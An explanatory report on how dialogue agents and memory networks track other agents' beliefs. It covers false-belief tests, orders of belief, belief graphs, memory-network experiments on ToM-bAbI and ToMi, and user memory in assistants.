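# How dialogue agents track what others believe: belief graphs, memory networks and first-order theory of mind

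## What it takes to track another agent's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to use them to predict what they do. Psychologists have studied it mostly in children and apes. It is also useful in software that converses, plays games or plans with a human. A system with a good idea of what its partner believes can leave out what the partner already knows, correct the partner's false beliefs, and anticipate the partner's next move. Some of these systems record the partner's beliefs explicitly, often in a graph whose nodes represent people, places and objects. Below, "tracker" means the system that keeps this record, and "target" means the agent whose beliefs it records.

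The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who were studying chimpanzees. They called it a theory because nobody can observe a mental state directly and because inferences about mental states can be used to predict behaviour. A belief tracker likewise has to infer a person's beliefs from their movements or typed words.

Explaining an action usually requires both a belief and a desire. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on theory of mind gives the example of a woman who searches through her purse because she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. Unlike a belief, knowledge must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of two friends who agree that Napoleon was Greek. They can believe this but can't know it, because it is false. A record of what someone knows can therefore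 be incomplete, but it can't contain anything false.

Children seem to understand ignorance before false belief. According to the encyclopedia entry, studies of hundreds of preschoolers in North America and Europe found that children first understand that people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, then that someone can be ignorant of a fact, and finally that someone can believe a falsehood. Children in China, Japan and Singapore understand ignorance before differing beliefs, but they still understand false belief last. Apes understand what others want and whether they know something, but it is doubtful whether they understand false beliefs.

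### The false-belief test

The standard test for that last step is a short story in which a character misses an event. This report uses the version from *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). Alice and Bob are together in a room that contains a basket and a box. Alice places some celery in the basket, then goes out. While she is away, Bob moves the celery to the box. The question is where Alice will look for it when she comes back.

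She will look in the basket. Younger children consistently say the box instead of guessing, so their scores start below chance and rise above it with age. They answer according to where the celery really is, as if everyone shared the same picture of the world.

The belief has to be false for the test to work. If Alice had stayed and watched, "the box" would be the right answer, but a child who had never thought about Alice's mind would give it too. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), a set of test conversations for language models, turns this point into a design rule called "non-merging", taken from the psychologists Quesque and Rossetti. Under this rule, a valid test must force the respondent to keep its own view apart from the other person's. Wimmer and Perner, who published an early version of the false-belief test in 1983, had already set a similar requirement. They wrote that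 understanding such a belief takes "explicit representation of the wrongness of this person's belief" relative to what one knows oneself (abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry). The best-known version, with Sally and Anne in place of Alice and Bob, comes from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which used it to compare autistic children with normally developing children and children with Down's syndrome.

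### Orders of belief

Questions about the same story can differ in order. The order of a question is the number of minds one has to reason through to answer it.

| Question, after Bob has moved the celery | Order | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the celery? | zeroth | box |
| Where does Bob think it is? | first | box |
| Where does Alice think it is? | first | basket |
| Where does Bob think Alice thinks it is? | second | basket |
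| Where does Alice think Bob thinks it is? | second | basket |

The order of a belief is separate from whether it is false. The questions about Bob and Alice are both first-order, but only the one about Alice is a useful test, because her belief is false and Bob's is true. The last row has a false belief about a belief. Alice left Bob in a room with the celery in the basket and has no reason to think he touched it. In May 2023, Sclar and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, where Bob thinks Alice will look. It answered that he thinks she will look in the box, on the grounds that Bob had moved the celery there. Young children make the same error on first-order questions.

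Papers number the orders of theory of mind differently, so readers need to check how each one counts. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) work with repeated economic games. A zero-order player learns only from its own payoffs, a first-order player estimates from past rounds what the opponent tends to do, and a second-order player allows for the opponent doing the same in return. A first-order player can therefore rely on a tally of the opponent's habits without attributing any beliefs, and only the second-order player credits the opponent with beliefs. *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Utility* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) places each agent's own beliefs and desires at "Level 1", so an agent can be at that level while modelling only itself. The paper also uses the philosophers'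 phrase "second-order representations" for what any theory of mind requires. The phrase means a representation of someone's representation, which is the first-order case in the table.

From here on, this report uses the table's convention, in which zeroth-order is the state of the world, first-order is what Bob believes about it, and second-order is what Bob believes Alice believes. The tracker's own beliefs don't add an order, so its belief about where the celery is counts as zeroth-order, even if it is uncertain or mistaken.

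### Seeing only part of the world

That last point matters because many systems described as having "beliefs" have only zeroth-order ones. These systems need beliefs because of partial observability, which means that the agent sees only part of the state of the world and must keep beliefs about the rest. The usual formal model, the partially observable Markov decision process, has a hidden state $S_t$ at each time $t$. The probability of the next state, given the current state and the action $A_t$, is $p(S_{t+1} \mid A_t, S_t)$, and the probability of what the agent observes is $p(O_t \mid A_t, S_t)$. The agent gets the observations $O_t$ but never the state itself, so it has to keep an estimate of the state from one step to the next.

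A robot in Alice's place sees the celery go into the basket, leaves the room, and keeps "celery in basket" in memory. After Bob moves the celery, that entry is wrong. The robot now has a false belief, but it hasn't attributed one to anyone, because its memory contains nothing about Bob's mind or anyone else's. It also can't tell that the entry is false, since it has no better information to compare it with. The text-game agent in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games* (Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) keeps this type of record. It estimates the true state of the game from what it has read so far.

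Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, distinguish tracking the state of the world from inferring what others believe about it. In their formal treatment, inferring beliefs enlarges the hidden state to include the agents' memories and observations as well as the physical environment. The tracker must then also estimate, for example, what Alice last saw in the basket. The methods for handling uncertainty can stay much the same.

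### The example as a graph and as a tensor

A belief graph has a node for each entity and a labelled edge, or arrow, for each relation. After Bob's move the tracker's graph of the world has four edges:

- celery –in→ box
- basket –in→ room
- box –in→ room
- Bob –in→ room

A graph of Alice's beliefs has the same last three edges, and in place of the first it has celery –in→ basket.

Neural networks work on numbers, so many systems store the graph as a table. Each row is the entity an edge starts from, each column the entity it points to, and a 1 means that the edge exists. Here is the table of the relation "in" for the world after the move:

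| from \ to | Alice | Bob | celery | basket | box | room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| celery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| basket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice's row is empty because she has left the only room in the story. In the table for Alice's beliefs, the 1 in the celery row moves one column to the left.

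A second relation, say "carries", needs a second table of the same size, and the stack of tables is the adjacency tensor. The entry $G_{r,i,j}$ is the strength of relation $r$ from entity $i$ to entity $j$. Two relations and six entities make 72 numbers. Adhikari and colleagues use 10 relation types and 99 entities, which make 98,010 numbers, and they let each number vary between −1 and 1 instead of restricting it to 0 or 1. Most events change very few entries (Bob's move changes two), so it makes sense to compute only the change, the graph update $\Delta g_t$, and combine it with the previous graph to get $G_t = G_{t-1} \oplus \Delta g_t$, where $\oplus$ is whatever operation the system uses to apply the update.

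The indices $r$, $i$ and $j$ don't identify whose belief a tensor records. The tensor has the same form whether it holds Alice's beliefs, Bob's or the tracker's own. Calling it a "mental state" doesn't show whose beliefs it holds, so one has to check its inputs. To hold several agents' beliefs, a system needs several tensors or an additional label for the agent. Sclar and colleagues' system, for example, keeps a separate graph for each character.

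### Four conditions for first-order tracking

There is no agreed test for whether a system tracks first-order beliefs. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) complains that researchers have built partial models of machine theory of mind without first defining it. Cuzzolin's principles require, among other things, that a machine learn continually from experience and use its own way of thinking to simulate a person when it lacks evidence about them. The four conditions below are much narrower and are this reference's own. They are based on ways a tracker could fail the celery test or pass it by accident.

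1. The tracker keeps a separate record for the target. With one graph for everything, the only answer available to "where will Alice look?" is the tracker's own answer to "where is the celery?", which is the box.

2. That record changes only with what the target could have learned. An agent who perceives an event is a witness to it. Bob is a witness to the move and Alice is not, so his record changes and hers stays put. A tracker that copies every event into every record ends up with identical graphs and might as well have kept one. There is an opposite failure too. A tracker that never updates Alice's record at all will answer "basket" and look clever, until it meets a story in which she stayed and watched. ToMi, a set of machine-generated stories on the Sally-Anne plan, includes both kinds for this reason or one very like it: the second character may or may not leave before the object moves.

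3. The record has room for false beliefs. This can look like a consequence of the first two conditions, but it isn't. Imagine a tracker that stores, for each character, which of the currently true facts that character knows. The lists are separate, and only witnesses get new entries. When Bob moves the celery, "celery in basket" stops being a fact and drops off Alice's list, while "celery in box" never gets onto it. The tracker concludes that Alice has no idea where the celery is. That would be right for someone who had never seen the celery, and it is wrong for Alice, who will walk straight to the basket.

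4. The tracker uses the record in choosing what to say or do. In the test, the child has to read off an answer from Alice's picture of the world at the moment of pointing; having the picture somewhere does not help otherwise. For an agent in a conversation the condition asks for more than that. If Bob wants Alice to find the celery, he has reason to mention the box only if he takes her to believe it is in the basket.

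The fourth condition is the most open to dispute, since the original test requires only a prediction. The case for it is that an agent can have an accurate record of Bob's beliefs but never use it in a decision, so the record makes no difference to Bob. *Position* (2024), a paper on theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models, distinguishes "literal" theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, adapting one's own conduct to them. In its experiments, language models played simple matrix games with very simple partners, and they could score well on either kind while scoring poorly on the other. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing-doing gap.

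### Why conversation is harder to follow than events

When Bob moves the celery in plain view, an onlooker learns where it is now and that everyone watching knows this. Speech does not reliably provide both kinds of information. Suppose Bob moves the celery out of the basket, then phones Alice, who missed the move, and tells her that the celery is in the basket. If the tracker saw the move, it should leave the world graph and Bob's graph unchanged, because Bob is lying and his statement only shows what he wants Alice to believe. Alice's graph keeps its false edge, now supported by Bob's testimony. If the tracker did not see the move, Bob's statement is decent evidence that the celery is in the basket and that he thinks so.

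The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mentalist account of assertion, in which a speaker who asserts something expresses a belief and an intention that the hearer adopt it. In its example, Wilma tells Betty that Fred snores. Betty comes to believe it if she thinks Wilma is sincere and well informed, but if she suspects that Wilma is lying or mistaken, she learns only that Wilma said so. A tracker that records every assertion as a new belief of the hearer therefore assumes trust that may not exist, and adding the assertion to the world graph also assumes that it is true.

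Speakers also often mean something other than what their sentences literally say. Suppose Alice comes back, lifts the lid of the basket and says "Very funny." She has not mentioned celery, but the system should remove an edge from its record of her beliefs and add that she suspects Bob. How much people use theory of mind in such cases is unsettled. *At the heart of human communication* (Bambini and Lecce, 2025) introduces a collection of studies in which some skills, such as telling sincere from ironic or deceitful speech, look fairly independent of theory of mind in children between about three and nine. Other contributors hold that irony needs an advanced form of it. A dialogue system might therefore handle many exchanges without a belief record.

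Witnesses are also harder to track in conversation. Written stories often say outright that, for example, Carlos did not see this and so does not know where the apple is. Kim and colleagues chose conversations partly because people rarely supply such hints when they talk. In one of theirs, Kailey goes for coffee, the others discuss Linda's golden retriever, and Kailey returns. The tracker has to connect her remark about coffee with everything said before she came back to work out that she does not know the breed. This is ignorance, so the list-of-known-facts tracker under the third condition would get it right. People can also overhear what is not addressed to them, so a tracker cannot identify witnesses just by who is being addressed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on common ground gives the example of Polonius listening from behind a wall hanging in *Hamlet*, where Gertrude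 knows he is there and Hamlet does not.

A listener may also hear an utterance without understanding it. The same entry quotes a real exchange in which Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. She pauses and repeats "Have a car?", and she answers only after he confirms. Until she answers, Roger cannot assume that she has understood his question. Psychologists call this back-and-forth grounding. It builds up common ground, the information that the parties to a conversation believe they share.

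Common ground requires more than two people holding the same belief. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and separately sends Barney the same message. In a second version, she emails both men at once. Both men believe she is coming in either version, but only in the second does each also know that the other has been told. One common definition of common ground requires that they each believe it, each believe that they each believe it, and so on without end. The first four levels alone contain 30 separate propositions for two people and 120 for three. A tracker that stops at first order cannot distinguish the two versions of the story, because its records of what Fred and Barney believe are identical in both.

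## Memory networks: recalling knowledge and tracking false beliefs

A system that tracks beliefs has to store its record between events. A memory network is a neural network that stores items in separate slots and reads them by attention, a set of weights that determines how much each slot contributes to the output. Researchers have filled these networks with encyclopedia sentences to talk about and, in separate work, with false-belief stories to answer questions about. The networks that read stories are much better described as models of mental states than the ones that read encyclopedias, though both have been treated as such.

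### Storing and reading

Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017), in *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, give a compact account of a standard version, the End-to-End Memory Network of 2015. The network takes in a story sentence by sentence. For each sentence $x_i$ it stores two vectors (lists of numbers): $m_i$, which it will compare with questions, and $c_i$, from which it will build answers. It also turns the question into a vector $u$. The weight on slot $i$ is then

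$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u^\top m_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u^\top m_j)}$$

where the dot product $u^\top m_i$ grows as the two vectors point more nearly the same way. The network adds up the stored answers in proportion to their weights, $o = \sum_i p_i c_i$, and a final function $f(o + u)$ picks a word from the vocabulary.

The celery story fills three slots: Alice puts the celery in the basket, Alice leaves, and Bob moves the celery to the box. If "Where is the celery?" has dot products of 1, 0 and 2 with these slots, the weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so Bob's move dominates and the answer is "box". "Where will Alice look?" is harder. The first slot should get the most weight, but only because the second records that Alice left, and a single reading compares the question with each sentence separately. The network therefore reads several times. After each reading, or "hop", it adds the output to the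 question vector and uses the sum as the next question. In principle, one hop can retrieve Alice's departure and the next can retrieve what happened before it.

### A wizard with an encyclopedia

Chatbots of the late 2010s mostly relied on what their weights had absorbed in training, an approach that Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) call "generate and hope". Their *Wizard of Wikipedia* project aimed to build one that looks things up. They began by pairing crowdworkers. The "wizard" plays an expert and, before each reply, can read Wikipedia passages that a search system retrieves based on the conversation so far. The "apprentice" plays a curious learner and sees none of them. The wizard clicks the one sentence that the reply will draw on, or "no sentence used" (which happened 6.2% of the time), and then writes the reply. The wizard has about 61 sentences to choose from each turn, so the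 clicks record which fact a person thought worth bringing up at that moment.

The resulting dataset contains 22,311 dialogues with 201,999 turns on 1,365 topics, including Gouda cheese, bowling and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Dinan and colleagues then trained networks to take the wizard's place and tested them on 965 new dialogues on topics from the training set ("seen") and 968 dialogues on 58 topics outside it ("unseen").

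The network's memory is Wikipedia, with 5.4 million articles and 93 million sentences. Attention over all of them would take too much computing, so an ordinary search engine narrows them down. It searches separately for the topic and for each of the last two turns, ranks articles by the words and phrases they share with the query, and keeps the first paragraph of the top seven articles from each search. The system splits these paragraphs into sentences and puts the article's title in front of each. A Transformer, the type of network on which today's language models are built, converts each sentence and the dialogue into vectors. Dot products between the sentence vectors and the dialogue vector give the attention weights, as in the celery example.

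The retrieval model adds the weighted sum of the knowledge vectors to the dialogue vector and returns the utterance from the training set whose vector is closest to the result. The two generative models take only the sentence with the highest weight, join it to the dialogue and write a reply word by word.

The end-to-end generator learns to select and to write at the same time, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{knowledge}}$$

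The first term is large when the network gives a low probability to the reply that the human wizard wrote. The second is large when attention puts little weight on the sentence that the wizard clicked. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and when it is zero, the loss does not directly train the network on which sentence to use.

The two-stage generator has one model trained to select a sentence of knowledge and another trained to write the reply, so a bad selection leaves the writing model with a useless sentence. To prepare it for this, Dinan and colleagues introduced "knowledge dropout", withholding the knowledge for a fraction of the training time so that the model also learns to reply from the dialogue alone. Knowledge dropout also made training faster.

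Selecting the sentence turned out to be hard. The table gives the percentage of turns on which each method picked the wizard's sentence.

| Method | Seen topics | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Word overlap | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Simple memory network (ignores word order) | 23.0 | 8.9 |
| Transformer | 22.5 | 12.2 |
| Transformer, first trained on Reddit | 24.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, also trained on question answering | 25.5 | 22.9 |

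A score of one in four is better than it looks, because several of the 61 sentences may suit the same reply. Training on Reddit helps mainly with unseen topics, where it nearly doubles the Transformer's score.

In the full task, the retrieval model had to find the wizard's actual reply among 99 random ones. A Transformer trained on Reddit but given no knowledge succeeded 79.0% of the time on seen topics and 54.0% on unseen ones. Adding the memory raised these figures to 86.8% and 69.8%, and supplying the knowledge sentence the wizard had used raised them to 91.6% and 82.3%.

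The generators are scored on perplexity, which is lower when the network gives the real reply a higher probability, and on F1, which measures the word overlap between the generated reply and the real one.

| Generator | Perplexity, seen | F1, seen | Perplexity, unseen | F1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | 41.8 | 17.8 | 87.0 | 14.0 |
| End-to-end, selects its own sentence | 63.5 | 16.9 | 97.3 | 14.4 |
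| Two-stage with dropout, selects its own sentence | 46.5 | 18.9 | 84.8 | 17.3 |
| End-to-end, given the wizard's sentence | 23.1 | 35.5 | 32.8 | 32.2 |
| Two-stage with dropout, given the wizard's sentence | 28.6 | 30.6 | 43.7 | 28.0 |

The right knowledge helps a great deal. But when the end-to-end generator has to select the knowledge itself, it does worse than the model without knowledge on three of the four measures, and the two-stage generator is only somewhat better.

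People who chatted with the systems rated how much they liked the conversation on a scale from 1 to 5. On seen topics, the two-stage generator scored 2.92, compared with 2.11 for a generator without knowledge. The retrieval model scored 3.43 with the memory and 3.33 without it, a difference that was not significant. Human partners scored 4.13.

### Whose knowledge is in the memory?

Qiu and colleagues, who later built a dialogue agent with a "mental state" graph, cite the Wikipedia network as their first example of efforts to "model human mental states". They are right in the sense that knowledge is a mental state and the network stands in for a human wizard, even learning from the wizard's clicks. But the knowledge is the speaker's own, a store of facts about the world, which the previous section called zeroth-order.

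This memory does not store what the apprentice believes. It holds candidate sentences that the apprentice, by design, cannot see, and the search would return the same sentences for the same dialogue whoever was typing. If the apprentice thinks that armadillos are reptiles and says so, the search may well find a sentence that classes them as mammals, and the reply may correct the mistake, but the memory would not record that the apprentice had made it.

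In one of the sample dialogues between two people, the apprentice starts by mentioning that they work as a lifeguard. The wizard's passages include a definition of a lifeguard, but the wizard skips it, says that lifeguards in some places also carry out mountain rescues, and asks whether that is part of the apprentice's job too. To choose that sentence, the wizard had to consider what a lifeguard would already know. A network trained on thousands of such choices could pick up some of this habit, because its input includes the apprentice's words, but it would still have no record of what the apprentice knows.

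The networks' conversations suggest that they learned little. In a chat with a person about steak, the retrieval model stated that the word "steak", used without qualification, normally refers to beefsteak, then repeated this in its next message. In a chat about dairy farming, the two-stage generator gave the release date of the first iPhone twice. A crude list of what the partner had already heard would have prevented the repetition, but not the first, irrelevant mention of the iPhone.

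### Giving a memory network the false-belief test

For their own experiments on a character's beliefs, Grant and colleagues wrote templates for short stories in which Sally puts milk in the pantry and Anne moves it to the fridge. In the test stories, Sally either sees the move or is out of the room, and the question is where she searched for the milk. The story never mentions her belief. The researchers trained some networks on stories that state a belief and ask about an action, some on stories that describe actions and ask about a belief, some on stories like the test, and some on mixtures.

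Networks trained on stated beliefs passed the false-belief test but failed the true-belief one. Grant and colleagues suspect that the networks took a shortcut, finding the sentence that mentions both Sally and a container and answering with that container. Sally put the milk in the pantry, so the shortcut gives "pantry" whether or not she saw the milk being moved. That answer is correct only if she missed the move. A tracker that never updates Alice's record fails the true-belief test in the same way.

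After training on how actions lead to beliefs and how beliefs lead to actions, the network also failed to combine the two to predict how one action leads, through a belief, to another. Even when it had trained on stories of the same form as the test, half with true beliefs and half with false ones, its median accuracy was about 55% on each test, compared with 50% for choosing at random between the two containers in the story.

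Grant and colleagues then gave every character a memory. Their multiple-observer model needs a table of who witnessed what, with a row for each sentence and a column for each character. An extra column stands for an "oracle" that observes everything. For the celery story it would look like this:

| Sentence | Oracle | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice puts the celery in the basket | 1 | 1 | 1 |
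| Alice leaves the room | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob moves the celery to the box | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model makes one copy of the story per column, leaves out the sentences marked 0, and stores each copy in its own memory. Alice's memory therefore has no trace of the box. The model puts the question to every memory, gets an output $o_\ell$ from each, and applies attention a second time to weigh the memories against one another:

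$$r_\ell = \frac{\exp(u^\top o_\ell)}{\sum_n \exp(u^\top o_n)}, \qquad \hat{a} = f\Big(u + \sum_\ell r_\ell\, o_\ell\Big)$$

With all the weight on the oracle, this is the ordinary memory network again.

Accuracy rose under every training regime and was close to perfect on both tests after training on a mixture of all the story types. The weights $r_\ell$ showed that the model drew on Sally's memory in false-belief stories and had no preference in true-belief stories, because the memories were then identical.

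So separate memories helped, and they satisfy the first condition for first-order tracking. They also allow for false beliefs, because an outdated sentence stays in Sally's memory after it has stopped being true. The result is weaker than it looks on the second condition, because the researchers supplied the table of witnesses along with the stories. They acknowledge that a model would normally have to infer it. This model learned whose memory to consult, but it didn't have to work out that Alice's absence matters, which is most of what the celery test requires.

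### Harder questions and a suspicious success

A model that answers one belief question correctly may have lost track of where the milk really is, so Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) asked four types of question in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*: where the milk was at the beginning, where it is now, where Sally will look, and where Anne thinks Sally will look. They also added a third kind of story, in which Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk and leaves too, and Sally comes back and sees the milk through its transparent container. Sally now has a true belief about where the milk is, but Anne wrongly thinks Sally still believes it is in its original place. Later papers call the dataset ToM-bAbI because it builds on bAbI, a collection of toy reading tasks.

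The dataset has an easy version with one episode per story and a harder version with several, where the network has to find the relevant one. Nematzadeh and colleagues counted a model as successful only if it scored above 95% throughout. All their models got everything right in the easy version, but none succeeded in the harder one, where the plain memory network scored 82.4% overall and the multiple-observer model 91.1%. On the central question of where Sally will look after missing the move, the two models scored 17.3% and 56.4%. When Sally had come back and seen the milk, they scored 56.4% and 90.3%.

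Separate memories also made the model more robust to irrelevant sentences. When the researchers added these to the test stories, its score fell by 3.7 percentage points, the smallest drop of any model. But across repeated training runs it did slightly worse than the plain network on questions about where the milk had been at the beginning, and two networks without a separate memory for each character scored higher overall. The recurrent entity network, which keeps a slot for each person or thing and updates it as the story goes on, scored 93.7%. The relation network, which compares sentences in pairs, scored 94.3% but fell to 76.8% with the irrelevant sentences added.

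The multiple-observer model can in principle answer second-order questions, even though it has no memory for what Anne thinks Sally has seen. In the story where Sally returns after Anne has left, Anne's memory does not include Sally's return. Someone reading only that memory would conclude that Sally still expects the milk to be in its old place, which is what Anne thinks.

The plain network showed an odd pattern in some of these experiments. It could answer second-order questions and fail first-order ones, the reverse of what psychologists find in people. Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, found the reason by looking at which sentences received attention. The correct answers follow this pattern:

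| Question | Sally stays | Sally misses the move | Sally misses it, then returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will Sally look? | new place | old place | new place |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | new place | old place | old place |

The network can answer the second-order question just by checking whether the story contains the word "exited". If it does, the answer is the old place. This check doesn't work for the first-order question, because two of the stories contain "exited" but have different answers. To test this explanation, Burns and colleagues changed the data so that when Sally missed the move, the first-order answer was wrongly given as the new place. The network then matched the altered data on every first-order question, because it had been sorting stories into types.

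In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019) wrote a short list of rules that solves ToM-bAbI perfectly without identifying a character, so a perfect score on this dataset is not evidence of theory of mind. For "where will Sally look", the rule checks whether "exited" occurs after the last sentence of the form "the milk is in the fridge". If so, it returns the milk's last location before the final "exited". If not, it returns the milk's latest location.

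Le and colleagues also trained the plain memory network again and got 90.7% on the harder version, where Nematzadeh and colleagues had reported 82.4%. They could not establish why, but suggest they had tuned it more thoroughly. It now scored 98.6% on first-order questions. This weakens the best evidence for separate memories on these stories, since a well-tuned network without them does about as well as the multiple-observer model.

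### ToMi

As a replacement, Le and colleagues built the ToMi dataset mentioned in the previous section. One random generator produces all the stories, so a story's form no longer gives away its type. The generator adds unrelated characters who enter and leave, inserts distracting sentences such as "Oliver dislikes the kitchen", and varies the order of exits, moves and returns. Each story comes with six questions: one about where the object is, one about where it was at first, and a first-order and a second-order question for each of the two main characters. Le and colleagues report the share of questions a model gets right and a stricter measure, joint accuracy, which is the share of stories where it gets all six right.

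| Method | Questions right | All six right | First-order, no false belief | First-order, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that solve ToM-bAbI | 77.5% | 36.5% | – | – |
| Memory network | 77.2% | 44.3% | 85.5% | 12.6% |
| Relation network | 86.0% | 57.4% | 96.4% | 10.4% |
| Recurrent entity network | 90.6% | 66.8% | 94.3% | 55.0% |

The last column matters most. The memory network and the relation network scored only 10 to 13% there, far below what guessing between two containers would give, so they must have made the same mistake repeatedly. They probably answered with the real location, as younger children do. This barely shows in the average over all questions, because most questions don't involve a false belief.

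ToMi showed the weakness of the networks of its time, though it has flaws, including some wrong answer labels. Models trained on stories of this kind also fail when the wording or the events change slightly.

### Going back to when Alice left

The recurrent entity network did best on false beliefs, although it tracks only the state of the world. *Textual Time Travel* (Arodi and Cheung, 2021) suggests that tracking the world may be nearly enough, because Alice's picture of the room is correct when she leaves. If the network saves a snapshot of its whole memory after every sentence, it can answer questions about Alice's beliefs from the snapshot taken when she left.

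The simpler of their two models finds that moment by rule. For a first-order question, it uses the time the person left, or the end of the story if they never left or have come back. For a second-order question, it uses the earlier of the two people's times. In the celery story, both "where does Alice think it is?" and "where does Bob think Alice thinks it is?" use the time Alice left, so the answer to both is the basket. The other model learns to find the moment from questions such as "What is the location of Alice?", which Arodi and Cheung add to its training stories. At test time, the model answers that question after each sentence, labelling Alice's location as unknown, in the main room or elsewhere, and then goes back to the point at which she left.

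They corrected ToMi's labels and compared both models with the recurrent entity network:

| Accuracy on corrected ToMi | Entity network | Snapshots, by rule | Snapshots, learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, false belief | 68% | 94% | 98% |
| Second-order, false belief | 89% | 95% | 94% |
| First-order, true belief | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| Second-order, true belief | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| All questions | 90% | 93% | 92% |

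Without the step back in time, the new model did no better than the entity network, so the improvement came from the snapshots. Arodi and Cheung also tested the multiple-observer model on the corrected stories, which are messier. Like the other older networks, it did poorly on false beliefs, even though it gives each character a memory, and the entity network outperformed it.

The learned model's answers could depend on how a question was worded. When asked "Where is the spinach?" after each sentence of one story, it correctly tracked the spinach from container to container. When asked "What is the location of spinach?", it instead gave the movements of Ella, a character in the story. In its training data, questions worded that way had always been about a person.

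A snapshot represents Alice's beliefs with a past state of the scene, so no separate record is needed. This works as long as everything she believes was true at the same moment. Suppose Alice leaves the kitchen and, in the hall, watches someone move an umbrella. The snapshot from her exit matches her belief about the celery but shows the umbrella in its old place. A later snapshot may match her belief about the umbrella but not the celery. Or suppose Bob phones her and convinces her that the celery is in the fridge. It has never been there, so no snapshot can represent her belief. Lies and misunderstandings are common in conversation, and this design can't account for them.

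### Watching an actor instead of reading about one

*Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem without language. Its network, ToMMY, observes a simulated actor walking around a grid of rooms and picking things up. It then predicts what the actor wants and intends, what it will do next and which squares it will visit. An earlier network for this task, ToMnet, compressed the actor's whole history into one vector and tended to lose details from long ago. ToMMY stores the history in memory as pairs of vectors, one for matching and one for content. To make a prediction, it selects the ten events in the current episode most similar to the present situation and uses each to search the actor's past.

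Their false-belief test has three rooms. The actor starts in a room with coloured keys, crosses a room of distracting balls, and finds a box whose colour shows which key to fetch. While the actor is away, the keys may change places. The observer can see the new arrangement when the actor gets back, but the actor can see only a few squares ahead. To predict where the actor will walk, the observer has to recall the colour of the box and where the keys were at the start. ToMMY's predictions were closer to the actor's real path than ToMnet's. Its attention peaked on the two relevant events, the first visit to the keys and the discovery of the box.

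Unlike the Wikipedia network, ToMMY has a memory devoted to the target. It stores what the actor did and what was around it at the time, but it has no entry for a belief about the keys. Such a belief is at most implicit in the vector from which ToMMY makes its predictions, and nobody could read it directly as one can read Alice's column in the table of witnesses. The actors also follow a fixed program, so the network had a regular pattern to learn. ToMMY does not meet the fourth condition because it only makes predictions and takes no action that depends on what the actor believes.

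### What assistants remember about their users

Large language models have since outperformed these networks on the classic stories. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) report in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that such models solve false-belief tasks without a memory for each character. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) traces the ability to a single slot used for both belief and reality. External memory is still used in personal assistants, where it carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. Their designers often describe this stored information as beliefs.

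Dialogue agents' memories usually hold facts about the user. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, defines user memory as identity, preferences, routines, past commitments and notable events. In *HabitusMem* (2026), the "belief memory" contains the assistant's beliefs about the user's current preferences. The "belief store" in *PreCoMem* (2026) holds facts and hypotheses, each with a confidence score that rises with supporting evidence and decays without it. A hypothesis becomes a fact once its score is high enough. Even if all of this were accurate, the assistant might still be unable to tell whether the user knows that their flight has been cancelled. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) comes closer to modelling the user's mind by guessing at unspoken needs and searching the memory accordingly, though needs are closer to desires than to beliefs. It beat the strongest rival by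 24 percentage points on using memories aptly in conversation and by 9 on direct questions about them.

*EvoMemState* (2026) comes closest to recording what the user believes. Its instructions to the language model that writes the memory list "belief" as a type of entry, along with preference, experience and constraint. They also require the model to store what is true of the user separately from what the evidence in the dialogue shows about the world. Such a memory could hold "the user thinks the shop is open on Sundays" next to "the shop is closed on Sundays", as the third condition requires. The entries come from what the user says, so it would be harder to capture beliefs that can be inferred only from what a person has or hasn't witnessed.

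Who knows what matters more in group conversations, and memory systems handle these conversations badly. *GroupMemBench* (2026) tested such systems on questions whose answers depend on which user is asking, and the best one only matched a plain search by text similarity. Most memory systems compress a conversation into standalone facts, discarding who said what to whom.

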